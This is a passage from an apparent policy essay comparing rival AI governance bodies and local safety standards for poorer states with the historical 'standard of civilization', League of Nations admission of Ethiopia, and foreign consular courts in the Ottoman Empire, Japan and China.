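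One answer is that competition helps poorer states. A country that can get models, training and a vote in Shanghai has less reason to accept bad terms in Washington or Brussels, and both may offer more to keep it. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) argues that this is already happening. It describes a consensus statement on emerging technologies, which G20 ministers issued less than seven weeks after the Shanghai signing, as the beginning of an American response. But Chinese representatives also joined the statement, so it was hardly a rival offer, and general support for innovation does little to help a ministry that needs chips.

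How much competition weakens gatekeeping depends on whether a rival offers a substitute. Models often have one, since a Kenyan start-up that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one. Chips are harder to replace because China's are often less powerful. The European market has no substitute, and 38 votes in Shanghai would not change what the European Commission requires of a company that wants to sell in Europe.

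The opposite answer is that rival bodies force poorer states to pick a side. Schoemaker argues that Europe has some bargaining power because of its large market and chip-making equipment, but that a poorer state must "accept this patron or that one". Kapoor and Saad think WAICO makes blocs around the United States and China more likely, which would be uncomfortable for a country like India. The magazine India's World notes that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country has joined WAICO, and expects none to.

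So far, membership hasn't required exclusive loyalty. Kazakhstan joined WAICO in July and supported the Finnish and Norwegian appeal for control of frontier models in September. Cameroon also joined, although it observes the Council of Europe's work on AI, and Georgia belongs to both organisations. Brazil and Indonesia are in the G20. These cases suggest that smaller states are joining several groups, and there is little sign yet of anyone punishing them for it.

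Supply chains look more like blocs. The coalition Schoemaker describes makes membership conditional on alignment, and a state cannot be aligned with both sides. Brazil and Indonesia, both founding members of WAICO, are also among the five countries that November's American chip rule singled out. The stated reason was smuggling, and the timing doesn't prove that WAICO membership was a factor, but officials in other countries might well notice the coincidence before joining.

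Technical standards could also divide states into blocs without anyone demanding loyalty. Suppose European and WAICO tests each cost $100,000 a year and neither side accepts the other's results. A developer with $1 million in annual revenue that sold in both markets would spend 20% of its revenue on tests. It would probably choose one market, and if enough developers in its country chose the same one, the country would have joined a bloc without deciding to.

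Rival bodies also use up officials' time. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, who also sits on the UN's scientific panel, noted at the New Delhi launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once, in Africa, in China and through the UN, and asked them to coordinate. A ministry with three people working on AI cannot attend all of these networks' meetings. Schoemaker prefers regional collaboration, which would let several small states share the work and bargain together. Asia Times is similarly undecided about WAICO, which it thinks could become a platform for shared benefit or "another venue in which a rising power sets terms".

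### Whether local standards could shelter unsafe products and governments

A government that defines safety for itself can define it badly. It might pass a weak national chatbot because a minister's friends own the company, or fail a better foreign one to protect local firms. It might call a model unsafe because it generates criticism of the president.

A safety standard written by governments that restrict the press could easily treat dissent as a hazard, and several WAICO members restrict the press heavily. The United Nations panel cites a study across 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably, and suggests that state control of the media might shape models through their training data. Arindrajit Basu, quoted in India's World, says China hopes to win the Global South's support for a "state-centric governance vision of technology".

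Orembo's examples include identity schemes and welfare systems, which governments usually run, so a state that tested them would be judging itself. This is probably why she wants a regional institute to include civil-society groups, which often hear of harms long before officials report them. These groups also have conflicts of interest if technology companies or foreign donors pay for their work.

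The same objection applies to rich states. A critic in Lagos could fairly ask why a Nigerian standard should face more suspicion than a classified American one, or than the risk criteria that developers write for themselves under the EU's code.

The case for local standards depends on who is harmed when they are wrong. When a clinic in Nigeria uses an inaccurate AI translator, most of the victims are Nigerian, so Nigerians have the best claim to decide how much error to accept. When a country tries to attract AI companies by waiving tests of whether a model could help people make dangerous pathogens, people everywhere bear the risk, and its neighbours have good grounds to object. Poorer states therefore have a strong case for adding their own tests and a much weaker one for dropping tests for model risks like this one.

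Even a state that only adds tests can use them to block competitors or critics. Publishing the questions and results would make this easier to spot, since outsiders could check whether foreign and local products had faced the same test. An African Union institute would be somewhat independent of any one government, but at least some of its money would come from the governments whose systems it tested. A ministry that disliked a report on its identity scheme could threaten to stop paying.

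## How the standard of civilization decided which states had full rights

Nineteenth-century European lawyers had little doubt that they and their governments should judge whether a country was fit for equal treatment. They applied their test, the standard of civilization, to the Ottoman Empire, China, Japan, Siam (now Thailand) and Ethiopia, among others.

### The five requirements

Nobody codified the criteria for the standard of civilization, according to *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept*, an article about a group of scholars who study how states form a society with common rules. Europeans generally defined the standard by whatever forms of government they had at the time.

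The list that scholars now use is Gerrit Gong's reconstruction, from his 1984 book on the subject. Prott (1987), in *The Standard of 'Civilization'*, reviewed the book for international lawyers and set out its five requirements. A "civilised" state:

1. guarantees basic rights such as life, dignity, property, and freedom of travel, commerce and religion, especially to foreigners;
2. has an organised bureaucracy that runs the state with some efficiency and can organise its defence;
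3. follows international law, including the laws of war, and has courts, codes and published laws that give justice to foreigners and natives alike;
4. keeps permanent channels open for diplomacy;
5. broadly conforms to the norms of "civilised" international society, which rejected slavery, polygamy and suttee (the burning of widows).

A visiting official could have checked most of the first four, at least roughly. The fifth came close to requiring that a country resemble those judging it. Prott reports that Gong saw the standard as circular, because it reflected the norms of liberal Europe and Europeans then concluded that countries with other norms were not civilized. China, Japan and Siam had to compromise or abandon their own ideas of civilization.

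Fidler (2001), in *The Return of the Standard of Civilization*, thinks the test was narrower in practice. Following the international lawyer Georg Schwarzenberger, he argues that Western governments mainly asked whether a state was stable enough to keep its treaties, and whether it could and would protect foreigners' lives, liberty and property. They did not insist on a particular form of government or expect a ruler to treat his own subjects as well as he treated Europeans. This account fits the commercial treaties well but the Ottoman and Ethiopian cases less well, because European governments also took an interest in the sultan's Christian subjects and in slavery inside Ethiopia.

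### How jurists ranked humanity

James Lorimer, who taught law in Edinburgh, drew the starkest version of the line in 1883. He divided humanity into three classes.

| Class | Who belonged to it | Recognition due |
|---|---|---|
| Civilised | The states of Europe, their colonies where Europeans had settled, and the independent states of the Americas | Full |
| Barbarous | The Ottoman Empire, Persia, China, Siam, Japan | Partial |
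| Savage | Everyone else | Recognition as human beings, but not as states |

Under Lorimer's principle of reciprocity, a state could claim rights from others only if it was willing and able to grant them the same rights. He thought a people's religion largely determined whether they could meet this neutral-sounding rule. In his view, Christian states could meet it. China's moral philosophy impressed him, so he treated recognition of China as a question of fact whose answer might one day change. He believed that Islam claimed to be the only channel of God's law, and that no Muslim government could therefore ever accept other states as equals.

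He therefore thought that Ottoman reforms, which he considered dishonest, would not have improved the empire's international standing even if they had been honest. He applied the test to Ireland too, arguing that its Catholic ties to Rome would make it unsafe for England to recognise an Irish state.

John Westlake, a Cambridge professor, relied less on religion. In 1894 he asked whether a country had a government under which Europeans could live much as they did at home. In his 1905 textbook, Lassa Oppenheim argued that such judgments acquired legal force through recognition, because a state became a person in international law only when existing members of the "Family of Nations" recognised it. He described some states as partly inside this family and partly outside it, and he doubted Ethiopia's place even though it was Christian.

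Under Oppenheim's theory, a country could satisfy every requirement and still have no legal standing until the existing members recognized it. *A Conceptual History of Recognition*, a study of British legal writing, argues that British jurists used recognition to rank political communities, not to describe neutrally which states existed, and that this ranking made it easier for those at the top to exploit those at the bottom.

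### What a state below the line lost

Peoples in Lorimer's lowest class could lose their land and any legal protection. Westlake thought that international law governed civilised states' competing claims to such peoples' land, but that it left the treatment of the inhabitants to the conscience of whichever state won.

A state in the middle class kept its ruler and could sign treaties, but usually on bad terms. Capitulations limited its authority over foreigners, and it often lost control of its customs duties. Prott mentions the Treaty of Nanking (1842), which China signed under threat of British bombardment and which fixed Chinese tariffs at a low rate.

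Other governments might also make agreements about such a state without its consent. In 1906 Britain, France and Italy drew up a treaty on the future of Ethiopia. According to a League of Nations report in *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (Canada, Secretary of State for External Affairs, 1936), the three powers sent Emperor Menelik II a draft in July, and he reserved the right to consider it at length. On 5 December their agents advised him to acknowledge receipt, which he did. The powers signed the treaty a week later.

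In 1906 Britain, France and Italy promised to preserve Ethiopia's integrity, but also to act together to protect their own interests there if its political order broke down. In a separate agreement they undertook to supervise its arms imports. Ethiopia had defeated an Italian army at Adwa ten years earlier, and Italy had recognised its "absolute" independence as a result.

### The Ottoman Empire after 1856

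The Ottoman Empire was the first Muslim state that European governments formally admitted to their legal order. They admitted it after the Crimean War, in which Britain and France had fought on the sultan's side against Russia. In Article VII of the *Treaty of Paris of 1856*, the rulers of Britain, Austria, France, Prussia, Russia and Sardinia declared the empire "admitted to participate in the advantages of the Public Law" and the "System (Concert)" of Europe. They also promised to respect its independence and territory.

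The six rulers set no conditions, but weeks before the treaty the sultan had issued a reform decree covering many of the things Europeans looked for. In the text on World History Commons, a collection of primary sources, he promised to reform the prisons, abolish everything resembling torture and publish a complete law. Article IX of the treaty describes the decree as a spontaneous act of the sultan's will and denies the powers any right to interfere between him and his subjects. Reform was therefore formally voluntary, though in practice the sultan was announcing it to the governments whose armies had just defended him.

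The same treaty kept the empire in an unequal position. Article XXXII left the pre-war trade rules in force until the parties agreed on new ones, and foreigners kept their exemptions from Ottoman courts. Under other articles, an international commission went to Bucharest to investigate Wallachia and Moldavia, two principalities under the sultan's overlordship, and he could not send troops to intervene there unless the other powers agreed first. The treaty also limited Russia, which had lost the war. Russia gave up territory, and both it and the Ottomans had to give up their naval arsenals on the Black Sea. The Ottomans accepted their limits despite having been on the winning side.

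Many jurists later thought Article VII had made the empire a subject of international law for the first time. Others pointed out that European states had exchanged envoys and signed treaties with the sultans for centuries, and concluded that the empire had gained only a place in the Concert, the great powers' system of consultation. If they were right, the article changed the empire's diplomatic rank more than its legal rights.

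The promise to respect Ottoman territory did not last long. In 1878, after the Ottomans fought another war with Russia, Austria-Hungary occupied Bosnia and Britain took over the administration of Cyprus, though both had signed Article VII. Five years later, Lorimer still put the Ottomans in his second class.

### Ethiopia's admission in 1923

Ethiopia faced a more formal test because the League of Nations had written criteria for membership. Under Article 1 of its Covenant, a fully self-governing state could join if two-thirds of the Assembly agreed and the state gave effective guarantees that it intended to keep its international obligations. A committee added a questionnaire about an applicant's recognition, government, borders and conduct.

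*The League of Nations, Ethiopia, and the Making of States*, a history based partly on British diplomatic files, describes how little the great powers wanted Ethiopia to join the League. In 1919 Britain and Italy agreed to keep it from becoming a founding member. When it applied in August 1923, the British foreign secretary worried privately that admitting it would leave "no future ground for excluding anybody". Officials doubted that the government in Addis Ababa controlled its outlying provinces, where local rulers had great independence and slave raiders had devastated whole regions.

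The League's procedure made these doubts hard to use:

1. A subcommittee of seven states, including Britain, France and Italy, studied the application in private. It found Ethiopia self-governing but could not say how far the central government's power extended in remote provinces.
2. At the subcommittee's suggestion, Ethiopia signed a special declaration.
3. The full committee discussed the case in meetings with published minutes. An Australian delegate defended the idea of "degrees" of civilization, and others warned that such rankings would bring back prejudices of race and colour.
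4. The committee and then the Assembly voted unanimously to admit Ethiopia.

The British government told its delegate, Robert Cecil, to oppose Ethiopia's application, but the instructions arrived too late. By then Cecil had found that the questionnaire required him to prove that Ethiopia was unfit, in front of governments that might resent the attempt. Two powers could settle the matter in private in 1919, but in 1923 they would have had to persuade a committee open to every member.

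According to the text in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, the declaration committed Ethiopia to work for the complete suppression of slavery, follow existing rules on arms imports, and give the League's Council any information it required. Ethiopia also agreed to "take into consideration" the Council's recommendations on these obligations.

The condition on slavery had a sound moral basis, and an earlier Ethiopian emperor had accepted a similar duty in 1890. The League had also asked Albania and the Baltic states for special undertakings to protect minorities. But British officials knew that slavery existed in League mandates and in other likely member states. India had become an original member under British rule, without having to show that it governed itself. The history concludes that Ethiopia joined "on credit", meaning that delegates in effect set aside their doubts about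 its government in the hope that membership would improve it, and kept a right to supervise.

### How Italy reopened the question in 1935

For twelve years the League hardly used that right. In 1927, a British minister was asked whether Ethiopia had kept its assurances and said he knew of no League communication to Ethiopia on the matter (Hansard, 1927). League experts studied Ethiopian slavery, but no government proposed that the Council make recommendations about it.

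Italy had voted for Ethiopia's admission and signed a treaty of friendship with it in 1928, but later used Ethiopia's undertakings against it. In December 1934 Italian and Ethiopian troops clashed at Walwal, near the border of Italian Somaliland, and Ethiopia appealed to the League. On 3 September 1935 arbitrators found neither government responsible for the clash. The next day Italy gave the Council a long memorandum arguing that Ethiopia was unfit to be a member. Its delegate said that "Italy's dignity as a civilised nation" would suffer if it had to debate with Ethiopia as an equal.

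The memorandum accused Ethiopia of failing to suppress slavery, breaking the arms rules and being unable to govern itself or secure its borders. Italy also claimed that a state could not remain a member if it no longer met the fundamental conditions for entry. This argument would have let any stronger member reapply the entry test at will. Padmore (1937), in *Abyssinia Betrayed by the League of Nations*, quotes Mussolini expressing contempt for a tribunal before which "all the world's savages" could bring the great nations.

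Some British politicians accepted part of the argument. In July the MP William Davison had suggested that Ethiopia had forfeited its rights as a League member by breaking its promise on slavery. Samuel Hoare, the foreign secretary, answered that any complaint should go to the League, and that as far as he knew Ethiopia was doing its utmost to end slavery.

The Council's committee on the dispute gave a similar answer in its October report, which Canada published. It agreed that Ethiopia had made comparatively little progress against slavery, although the emperor had done all he could. It also said that only the Council could judge the special undertakings. The governments that admitted Ethiopia had known about its internal condition, which had improved since. Italy had not raised these complaints with the League before 4 September, almost nine months after Ethiopia's first appeal.

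Italian aircraft were bombing Adowa before the committee had finished. The League imposed sanctions, but Britain and France weakened them to avoid alienating Italy, and by 1938 both countries had recognised Italian rule in Ethiopia. The Italian army used poison gas in the war, which its government justified partly by calling Ethiopia barbaric.

Italy had wanted Ethiopia for decades and would probably have found another pretext without the declaration. But the declaration gave it a legal argument and gave others a reason to hesitate. Membership also helped Ethiopia, which could put its case in public and refute the accusations. Emperor Haile Selassie's speech to the Assembly in 1936 won wide sympathy abroad. According to the history, this may have strengthened Ethiopia's claim to independence, which it regained during the Second World War.

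### Three readings of the standard

Gong describes a society of European states that gradually took in the rest of the world. E-International Relations' *Civilizations and Global Hierarchies* quotes him comparing entry to joining a club, where some rule always separates those the members invite from those they do not. He traces how much China, Japan and Siam had to give up to enter, and he does not defend everything the members did. He ends by asking how the world can set common norms without trampling on other cultures, but he thinks some standard will persist wherever states differ in culture and power.

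The legal scholar Antony Anghie rejects the idea that European law was complete before it spread. In Fidler's summary of his work, nineteenth-century lawyers asserted a gap between civilised and uncivilised nations, then devised techniques for closing it. On this reading, colonial rule shaped what lawyers meant by sovereignty. The law developed partly by treating some peoples as not quite sovereign, so admitting more states would not by itself remove the inequality.

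In *Capitalism As Civilisation*, Tzouvala treats the standard as a pattern of argument that moves between two positions. Under the "logic of improvement", a non-Western country will gain equal rights once it makes the reforms capitalism requires, such as secure property and open trade. Under the "logic of biology", no reform can ever be enough because of some fixed difference of race or culture. A lawyer can use both in the same text, first promising equality and then withdrawing it.

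The three disagree most sharply about whether the offer of admission was real. Gong describes countries that adapted and were admitted. Tzouvala argues that the offer always came with a reason to refuse admission. Lorimer's treatise closely fits her description, since he held that China could eventually be admitted but Muslims could not. But he did not speak for governments, and six of them had already admitted the Ottoman Empire when he wrote.

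They also differ over causes. Gong emphasises the practical problem of dealings between societies with different laws, while Tzouvala emphasises the needs of an expanding capitalist economy. Her explanation works well for treaties that opened markets. It less clearly explains why Britain opposed Ethiopia's admission, when France supported it partly to protect trade through its colony at Djibouti.

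Military power is a simpler explanation of which states gained full rights, but only a partial one. *Das Mass der Zivilisation*, an essay Anghie wrote for the Berlin arts centre HKW, repeats a remark attributed to a Japanese diplomat after Japan's naval victory over Russia in 1905, that Europeans had accepted his countrymen as civilised once they proved "at least your equal in scientific butchery". But Ethiopia won at Adwa in 1896 and remained on the margins until 1923.

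Later scholars also disagree about Ethiopia's entry into the League. Arnulf Becker Lorca sees it as an imperfect shift from a cultural test towards factual criteria of statehood that anyone could apply. Rose Parfitt thinks the special undertakings preserved the old hierarchy, because Ethiopia met the ordinary criteria and still had to promise more. The history of the League case takes a position between the two. It argues, against Gong, that the questionnaire did not codify the old standard, since it contained fewer questions about internal government than nineteenth-century lawyers had asked. Delegates still kept those questions in mind, and Italy raised them again when they were useful.

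### Has the standard returned?

After 1945, European states lost the power to decide who belonged to international society, when the right of self-determination opened membership to nearly all peoples. The Statute of the International Court of Justice still lists principles of law recognised by "civilized nations" among its sources of law. Tzouvala describes how Soviet and Third World judges left out the word "civilized" when they applied the clause.

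Several scholars think the practice has survived as well. Gong proposed two possible successors, human rights and a standard of "modernity" based on technology and living standards. In 1998 the political scientist Jack Donnelly argued that respect for human rights had become a new standard of civilization. He largely welcomed it, because he thought a test that protects everyone from their own governments was better than one that protected European merchants.

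| Old standard | Modern counterpart, according to Fidler |
|---|---|
| Basic rights for Western residents | Civil and political rights for everyone |
| Markets open to foreign merchants | Freer trade in goods, services and capital |
| An organised bureaucracy | "Good governance" and measures against corruption |
| Western-style courts and codes | The rule of law, and democracy as a source of legitimacy |

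He considers the new standard more intrusive than the old one because it covers how a government treats its own citizens. Tzouvala adds rankings, creditworthiness and judgments about a state's willingness to fight terrorism, and Anghie adds the good-governance programmes of international institutions. Some writers still use the old term. *Schwarzenberger, Ukraine, and the Standard of Civilisation* (Chas, 2025) applies Schwarzenberger's account to the war in Ukraine.

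The term loses much of its meaning when used this broadly. A state that fails a human rights review today keeps its seat at the United Nations and control of its courts and tariffs, which China lost in the 1840s. European governments have also bound themselves by human rights treaties and answer to a court in Strasbourg, whereas no nineteenth-century tribunal examined whether Britain was civilised.

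Fidler admits that his thesis leaves out features of modern law that have no historical precedent, and he challenges critics to explain the dominance of liberal ideas some other way. But critics can accept that dominance and still deny that it amounts to an admission test, because an influential idea does not decide who has legal rights unless somebody can withhold something from states that don't conform to it. The parallel with the standard of civilization is stronger when a lender requires a poor country to change its laws in return for a loan, a condition that rich countries with no need to borrow never face.

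### Six questions for any admission test

The comparison is easier to make if it does not depend on the word "civilization". These six questions can be asked of any test that outsiders must pass:

1. Who is judged?
2. Who judges?
3. How definite are the criteria?
4. What can the judges withhold?
5. Do insiders meet the test themselves?
6. Does meeting it bring admission?

For the standard of civilization, the Ottoman and Ethiopian cases and the jurists' writings answer the first five.

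| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who is judged? | Whole states and peoples. A merchant in Istanbul with a spotless record had the same legal standing as any other Ottoman subject. |
| Who judges? | European and American governments, with help from their jurists. After 1920 the League's members voted on admission, which weakened the great powers' control without ending it. |
| How definite are the criteria? | Very vague before 1920. The League's questionnaire was clearer, but delegates applied it loosely and Italy later argued from broader ideas. |
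| What can the judges withhold? | Authority over foreigners, control of tariffs, a seat where others make decisions, and at worst any legal protection from conquest. |
| Do insiders meet the test? | Often they did not, and nobody checked. Russia still had serfdom when it helped to admit the Ottomans in 1856, and the United States still had slavery. |

The Ottoman Empire entered as a wartime ally without passing any test, and Ethiopia entered while delegates still doubted that it was ready, so neither case settles the sixth question. Countries that rebuilt their courts and legal codes on Western models and then asked for equal treatment provide better evidence.

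## Capitulations: did legal reform bring equal treatment?

Western governments told Japan and China that foreigners would answer to local judges once those judges were good enough. Japan rebuilt its courts and legal codes on European models, and the foreign courts there closed in 1899. China made similar reforms, but foreign courts remained there until 1943. The two histories are therefore a fair test of whether meeting the standard of civilization brought equal treatment.

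### How a sultan's favour became a foreigner's right

Capitulations began as a convenience for strong host states. In early medieval Europe, people often kept the law of their own community wherever they went, and Bishop Agobard remarked that five men might sit together, each under a different law. Tait Slys (2014), in *Definition and Early Origins of Extraterritorial Consular Jurisdiction*, describes how Italian trading cities and the Hanseatic League later arranged for consuls to settle their merchants' disputes abroad. Ottoman sultans already let their Christian and Jewish subjects run their own courts, so giving Venetian merchants similar freedom was a small concession, and it attracted trade.

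A grant lasted only as long as the reign of the sultan who made it. Tait Slys's *Extraterritorial Consular Jurisdiction in the Ottoman Empire* explains that a new sultan could change the terms, or refuse to renew them if the merchants had abused their privileges. The first well-documented grant to France dates from 1569, and an often-cited one from 1535 was probably only a draft. In a 1740 agreement with France that other countries used as a model, Sultan Mahmud I still called himself a distributor of crowns and the shadow of God on earth.

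By the end of the eighteenth century military power had shifted, and Western governments began to argue that the capitulations were treaties between two states that neither could end alone. Privileges that each new sultan could once withdraw thus became permanent. They also spread, because most-favoured-nation clauses gave one country whatever privileges the host had granted to another. Fifteen Western states eventually claimed the right to try their own citizens in the Ottoman Empire.

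In China the privilege followed Britain's defeat of the Qing Empire in 1842. Trade regulations of July 1843 put British offenders under their consul's jurisdiction. Historians disagree about how much pressure this concession required, since Qing officials often left foreign communities to discipline their own members. Britain obtained similar rights in Siam in 1855 and in Japan in 1858.

### An ordinary dispute

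Suppose a silk dealer in Shanghai in the 1880s sold goods to a British merchant who refused to pay. The defendant's nationality decided which court heard the case, so the dealer had to sue in a British court under English law. If the merchant claimed the silk was rotten and wanted damages, he had to sue the dealer before a Chinese magistrate, usually in the city's Mixed Court, where a foreign assessor sat beside the magistrate. If an American shared the debt, the dealer had to sue the American separately before the American consul.

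Each court also had little control over foreigners of other nationalities. A French witness could ignore the British court's invitation, and if he came and lied, the judge could not punish him for perjury. After 1906 the United States had a proper court in China, but few Chinese plaintiffs could afford to appeal, because appeals went to California, as Tait Slys's *Extraterritorial Consular Jurisdiction in China* notes.

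The Ottoman rules of 1740 were more favourable to the host state. A French consul judged quarrels between French merchants, but a dispute between a French merchant and an Ottoman subject went to an Ottoman judge, who had to wait for the French interpreter before hearing it. Over time, foreign courts took over these mixed cases whenever the defendant was one of their nationals. In *Rex v. Lawson*, a criminal case of 1912, a British judge accepted that custom favoured the Turkish courts but ruled that it had not cancelled Britain's treaty rights.

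Consuls were supposed to look after their countrymen, which made them poor judges of complaints against those countrymen. Britain answered this criticism by sending trained judges to new supreme courts in Constantinople in 1857 and Shanghai in 1865. This probably improved the quality of justice, but it also made the system more permanent.

The system became notorious through cases involving deaths. In 1886 the British freighter *Normanton* sank off Japan, and all its Japanese passengers drowned while the British officers and crew escaped in the lifeboats. A British court at Hyogo cleared the crew. After a public outcry, another British court jailed the captain for three months. In 1905 a bomb meant for the sultan killed 26 people in Constantinople, and a Belgian, Charles Edouard Joris, confessed to preparing and placing it. Turan Kayaoglu's *Legal Imperialism* (2010) recounts that an Ottoman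 court sentenced Joris to death, Belgium insisted that only its consul could try him, and the Ottoman government let him go.

Notorious cases may be a poor guide to daily practice. *Schattenboxen* (Berchtold, 2011), a review of Kayaoglu's book, complains that there are too few studies of what the consular courts did. The existing studies show that some courts attracted local litigants, while corruption and incompetence made others useless.

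### Protection from unsafe courts

Western governments argued that their citizens abroad needed the protection of their own judges until the host country's law became less brutal and more predictable. This concern had some basis. Chinese magistrates could use torture to extract confessions until the reforms of the 1900s. In 1784 a gunner on a British ship, the *Lady Hughes*, fired a shot near Canton that fatally wounded a bystander. The East India Company's committee reluctantly gave him up to Chinese officials, the emperor sentenced him to death, and the British refused to hand over suspects from then on.

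English law was harsh too. The jurist William Blackstone counted 160 capital offences in 1769, and Parliament kept the death penalty for stealing mail until 1835. Fear of bad courts also doesn't explain which countries had to accept foreign ones. Kayaoglu points out that Europeans complained about injustice in Latin America and demanded their own jurisdiction in Uruguay, but Western states never imposed consular courts in the region. Belgium and Greece ran courts in Ottoman territory, while the Ottomans had none in the small Balkan states, where many Muslims lived. The division was between Western and non-Western countries, regardless of how good a particular court was.

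Some British politicians found this embarrassing at the time. *A Victorian Embarrassment*, a history of the British debate, quotes Earl Grey telling the House of Lords in 1863 that London would not be safe from plunder for a day if French residents answered only to French authorities. Grey had Japan in mind. In 1860 Michael Moss, a British trader in Japan, had seriously wounded a Japanese guard while resisting arrest for illegal hunting. A consular court fined and deported Moss. The British minister tried to add three months in prison, but the Supreme Court of Hong Kong overruled him.

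British ministers answered such complaints by promising to give up jurisdiction gradually. In 1872 the foreign secretary, Lord Granville, told a Japanese delegation that Britain would do so "in precise proportion to their advancement in enlightenment and civilization". He offered no way of measuring that advancement, and no British government ever settled on one.

### Five endings

The table gives the dates of the treaties, but historians sometimes choose others. Kayaoglu, for instance, starts the Chinese case in 1833, when Parliament authorised a British court in China without asking the emperor, and ends the Egyptian case in 1914, when Britain declared a protectorate.

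| State | Start | Condition set | Who judged it | End | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire | Sultans' grants, from the sixteenth century or earlier | Legal reform, then a conference (promised in 1856, never held) | The Western powers | Unilateral abolition, September 1914; Treaty of Lausanne, 24 July 1923 | Military victory, a negotiated peace and promises of more reform |
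| Japan | Treaties of 1858 | European-style codes in force | Each treaty power, with Britain deciding first | Treaty of 16 July 1894, in force 17 July 1899; control of tariffs in 1911 | Legal reform, access to the interior and British interest in a friendly Japan |
| Siam | Treaty with Britain, 1855 | Modern codes, then a five-year trial period | Each treaty power | Treaties of 1937–38 | New codes, after earlier cessions of land |
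| China | Regulations and treaty of 1843 | British satisfaction with China's laws, their administration and "other considerations" (1902) | Britain; in 1926 a commission of the treaty powers | Treaties with Britain and the United States, 11 January 1943 | Wartime alliance, after nearly four decades of on-and-off reform |
| Egypt | Ottoman capitulations | Consent of all the powers | The powers with capitulations | Montreux Convention, 8 May 1937; Mixed Courts closed October 1949 | Alliance with Britain and a twelve-year transition |

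### The Ottoman Empire: reform without release, then release before reform

At the Paris peace conference of 1856, the Ottoman representative, Ali Pasha, complained that foreign jurisdiction created "a multiplicity of Governments within the Government". He pointed out that consular judges sided with their countrymen, that verdicts often went unexecuted, and that Ottoman subjects claimed foreign nationality to escape their own courts. The delegates agreed that the capitulations needed revising and recorded their wish to discuss revision at Constantinople. They never met there, and Western governments said the empire's legal system was not ready.

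Ottoman governments had already started to reform their legal system. They issued a partial criminal code in 1840 and a partial commercial code in 1850, then revised their codes on the French model. They allowed foreigners to own land, set up an appeal court in 1874 and published a constitution in 1876. In 1881 the foreign ministry told the embassies that it wanted to end the capitulations. All of them refused on the ground that the sultan could not cancel a treaty alone, which had nothing to do with the quality of his courts.

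In September 1914 the Ottoman government abolished the capitulations. The ambassadors of Germany, Austria-Hungary, Britain, France and Russia protested together, although their countries had been fighting one another for more than a month. Germany gave up its privileges in 1917, when the Ottomans were its allies, and Soviet Russia did the same in 1921.

At Lausanne the remaining powers still wanted safeguards. The president of the commission on foreigners said that Turkish justice had not yet "been able to give proof of its worth", and the commission's members asked for foreign judges in cases involving foreigners. The Turkish delegate, İsmet Pasha, saw this as the old system under another name and walked out in February 1923. The powers eventually settled for foreign legal advisers, who would serve for a few years and could not judge cases. Foreigners could also keep their own law for marriage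 and divorce.

Tait Slys concludes that Turkey's reforms, and its commitment to further ones, were most likely the deciding factor. The order of events makes this hard to accept in full. Turkey closed its religious courts in 1924 and adopted its Swiss-inspired civil code in 1926, after the foreign courts had gone. By 1923, however, Turkish troops had already beaten the Greek army, which Britain supported, and the Allies had demobilised most of their own troops and were reluctant to fight another war.

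### Japan: codes, and a good moment

Japan had met more of the legal conditions when Britain gave way, and China eventually built much the same institutions.

| | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Penal code and criminal procedure in force in 1882 | Qing code reformed from 1904; new criminal and procedure codes in 1928 |
| Civil law | First code shelved in 1892; new one in force in July 1898 | Drafts only until the code of 1929–31 |
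| Commercial law | Partly in force in 1893; new code in 1899 | New laws in 1929–31 |
| Courts | Highest court founded in 1875; national hierarchy set by a law of 1890 | Hierarchy under a Supreme Court set by a law of 1932; "modern" courts rose from 139 in 1926 to 406 in 1937 |

At first Western governments wanted more from Japan than legal codes. Japan's foreign minister, Inoue Kaoru, held two international conferences in Tokyo in the 1880s and won a provisional deal, but only by accepting foreign judges in Japanese courts. Gustave Boissonade, the French jurist who had drafted Japan's penal code, wrote a damning report on the plan. His report and public anger brought down the deal in 1887. Two years later another foreign minister, Ōkuma Shigenobu, tried to limit the foreign judges to the highest court, and he lost a leg when a nationalist threw a bomb at him.

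After that, no Japanese government could sign a treaty that provided for foreign judges, which strengthened Japan's bargaining position with Britain. Japan could also offer access to its interior, where British merchants wanted to trade. The old treaties confined foreigners to a few ports, and opponents of the government in parliament wanted officials to enforce those limits strictly. Britain was giving up fairly little, since only about 2,400 foreigners other than Chinese lived in Japan in 1887. British ministers were also watching Russia, which had begun its railway to the Pacific in 1891.

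The treaty that Britain signed with Japan on 16 July 1894 was to open Japan's interior and end consular courts, but no sooner than five years later. Japan's new civil code was not yet in force, and the Japanese government promised in writing not to activate the treaty until its codes were. The civil code took effect on 16 July 1898, a year and a day before the treaty did. Britain therefore signed on the basis of a promise of legal reform, and that condition governed when the treaty took effect.

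Britain signed nine days before the war in which Japan defeated China began at sea, so military success cannot explain its signature. Military success may well have helped Japan secure the later signatures. The United States signed in November 1894, after Japan's first big victories, and Germany and France signed in 1896.

Japan was still not treated as an equal in everything after foreign courts lost their jurisdiction there. It gained control of its tariffs only in 1911, six years after beating Russia. Foreigners with perpetual leases in the old settlements kept some tax exemptions, which a tribunal at The Hague upheld against Japan in 1905. In 1919 Japan asked for a statement of racial equality in the League of Nations Covenant. Most of the delegates who voted supported it, but the chairman, Woodrow Wilson, ruled that it needed unanimity.

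Japan also set up consular courts abroad like those it had been subject to at home. By 1926 it had 35 in China, more than any other country. Kayaoglu treats this as a reward for admission to the group of "civilized" states. The timing roughly fits in China but not in Korea, where Japan had obtained consular jurisdiction by treaty in 1876, long before Western states gave up their courts in Japan.

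### China: the conditions kept moving

In a commercial treaty of 1902, Britain promised China that it would give up its extraterritorial rights when satisfied with the state of Chinese law, the arrangements for administering it and "other considerations". The Qing government set up a codification commission in 1904 under Wu Tingfang, a British-trained lawyer, and Shen Jiaben, a legal scholar. They began drafting modern laws with help from Japanese advisers, and they prohibited torture to extract confessions. The dynasty fell in 1911, before most of the drafts took effect.

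At the Paris peace conference in 1919, China's new republic asked the powers to give up their extraterritorial jurisdiction. In return, it offered to finish five legal codes and open courts in every district where foreigners lived by 1924. Wilson and the French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, privately acknowledged that China had a case, but the conference referred the matter to the League of Nations. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the powers agreed to send a commission to inspect China's justice system.

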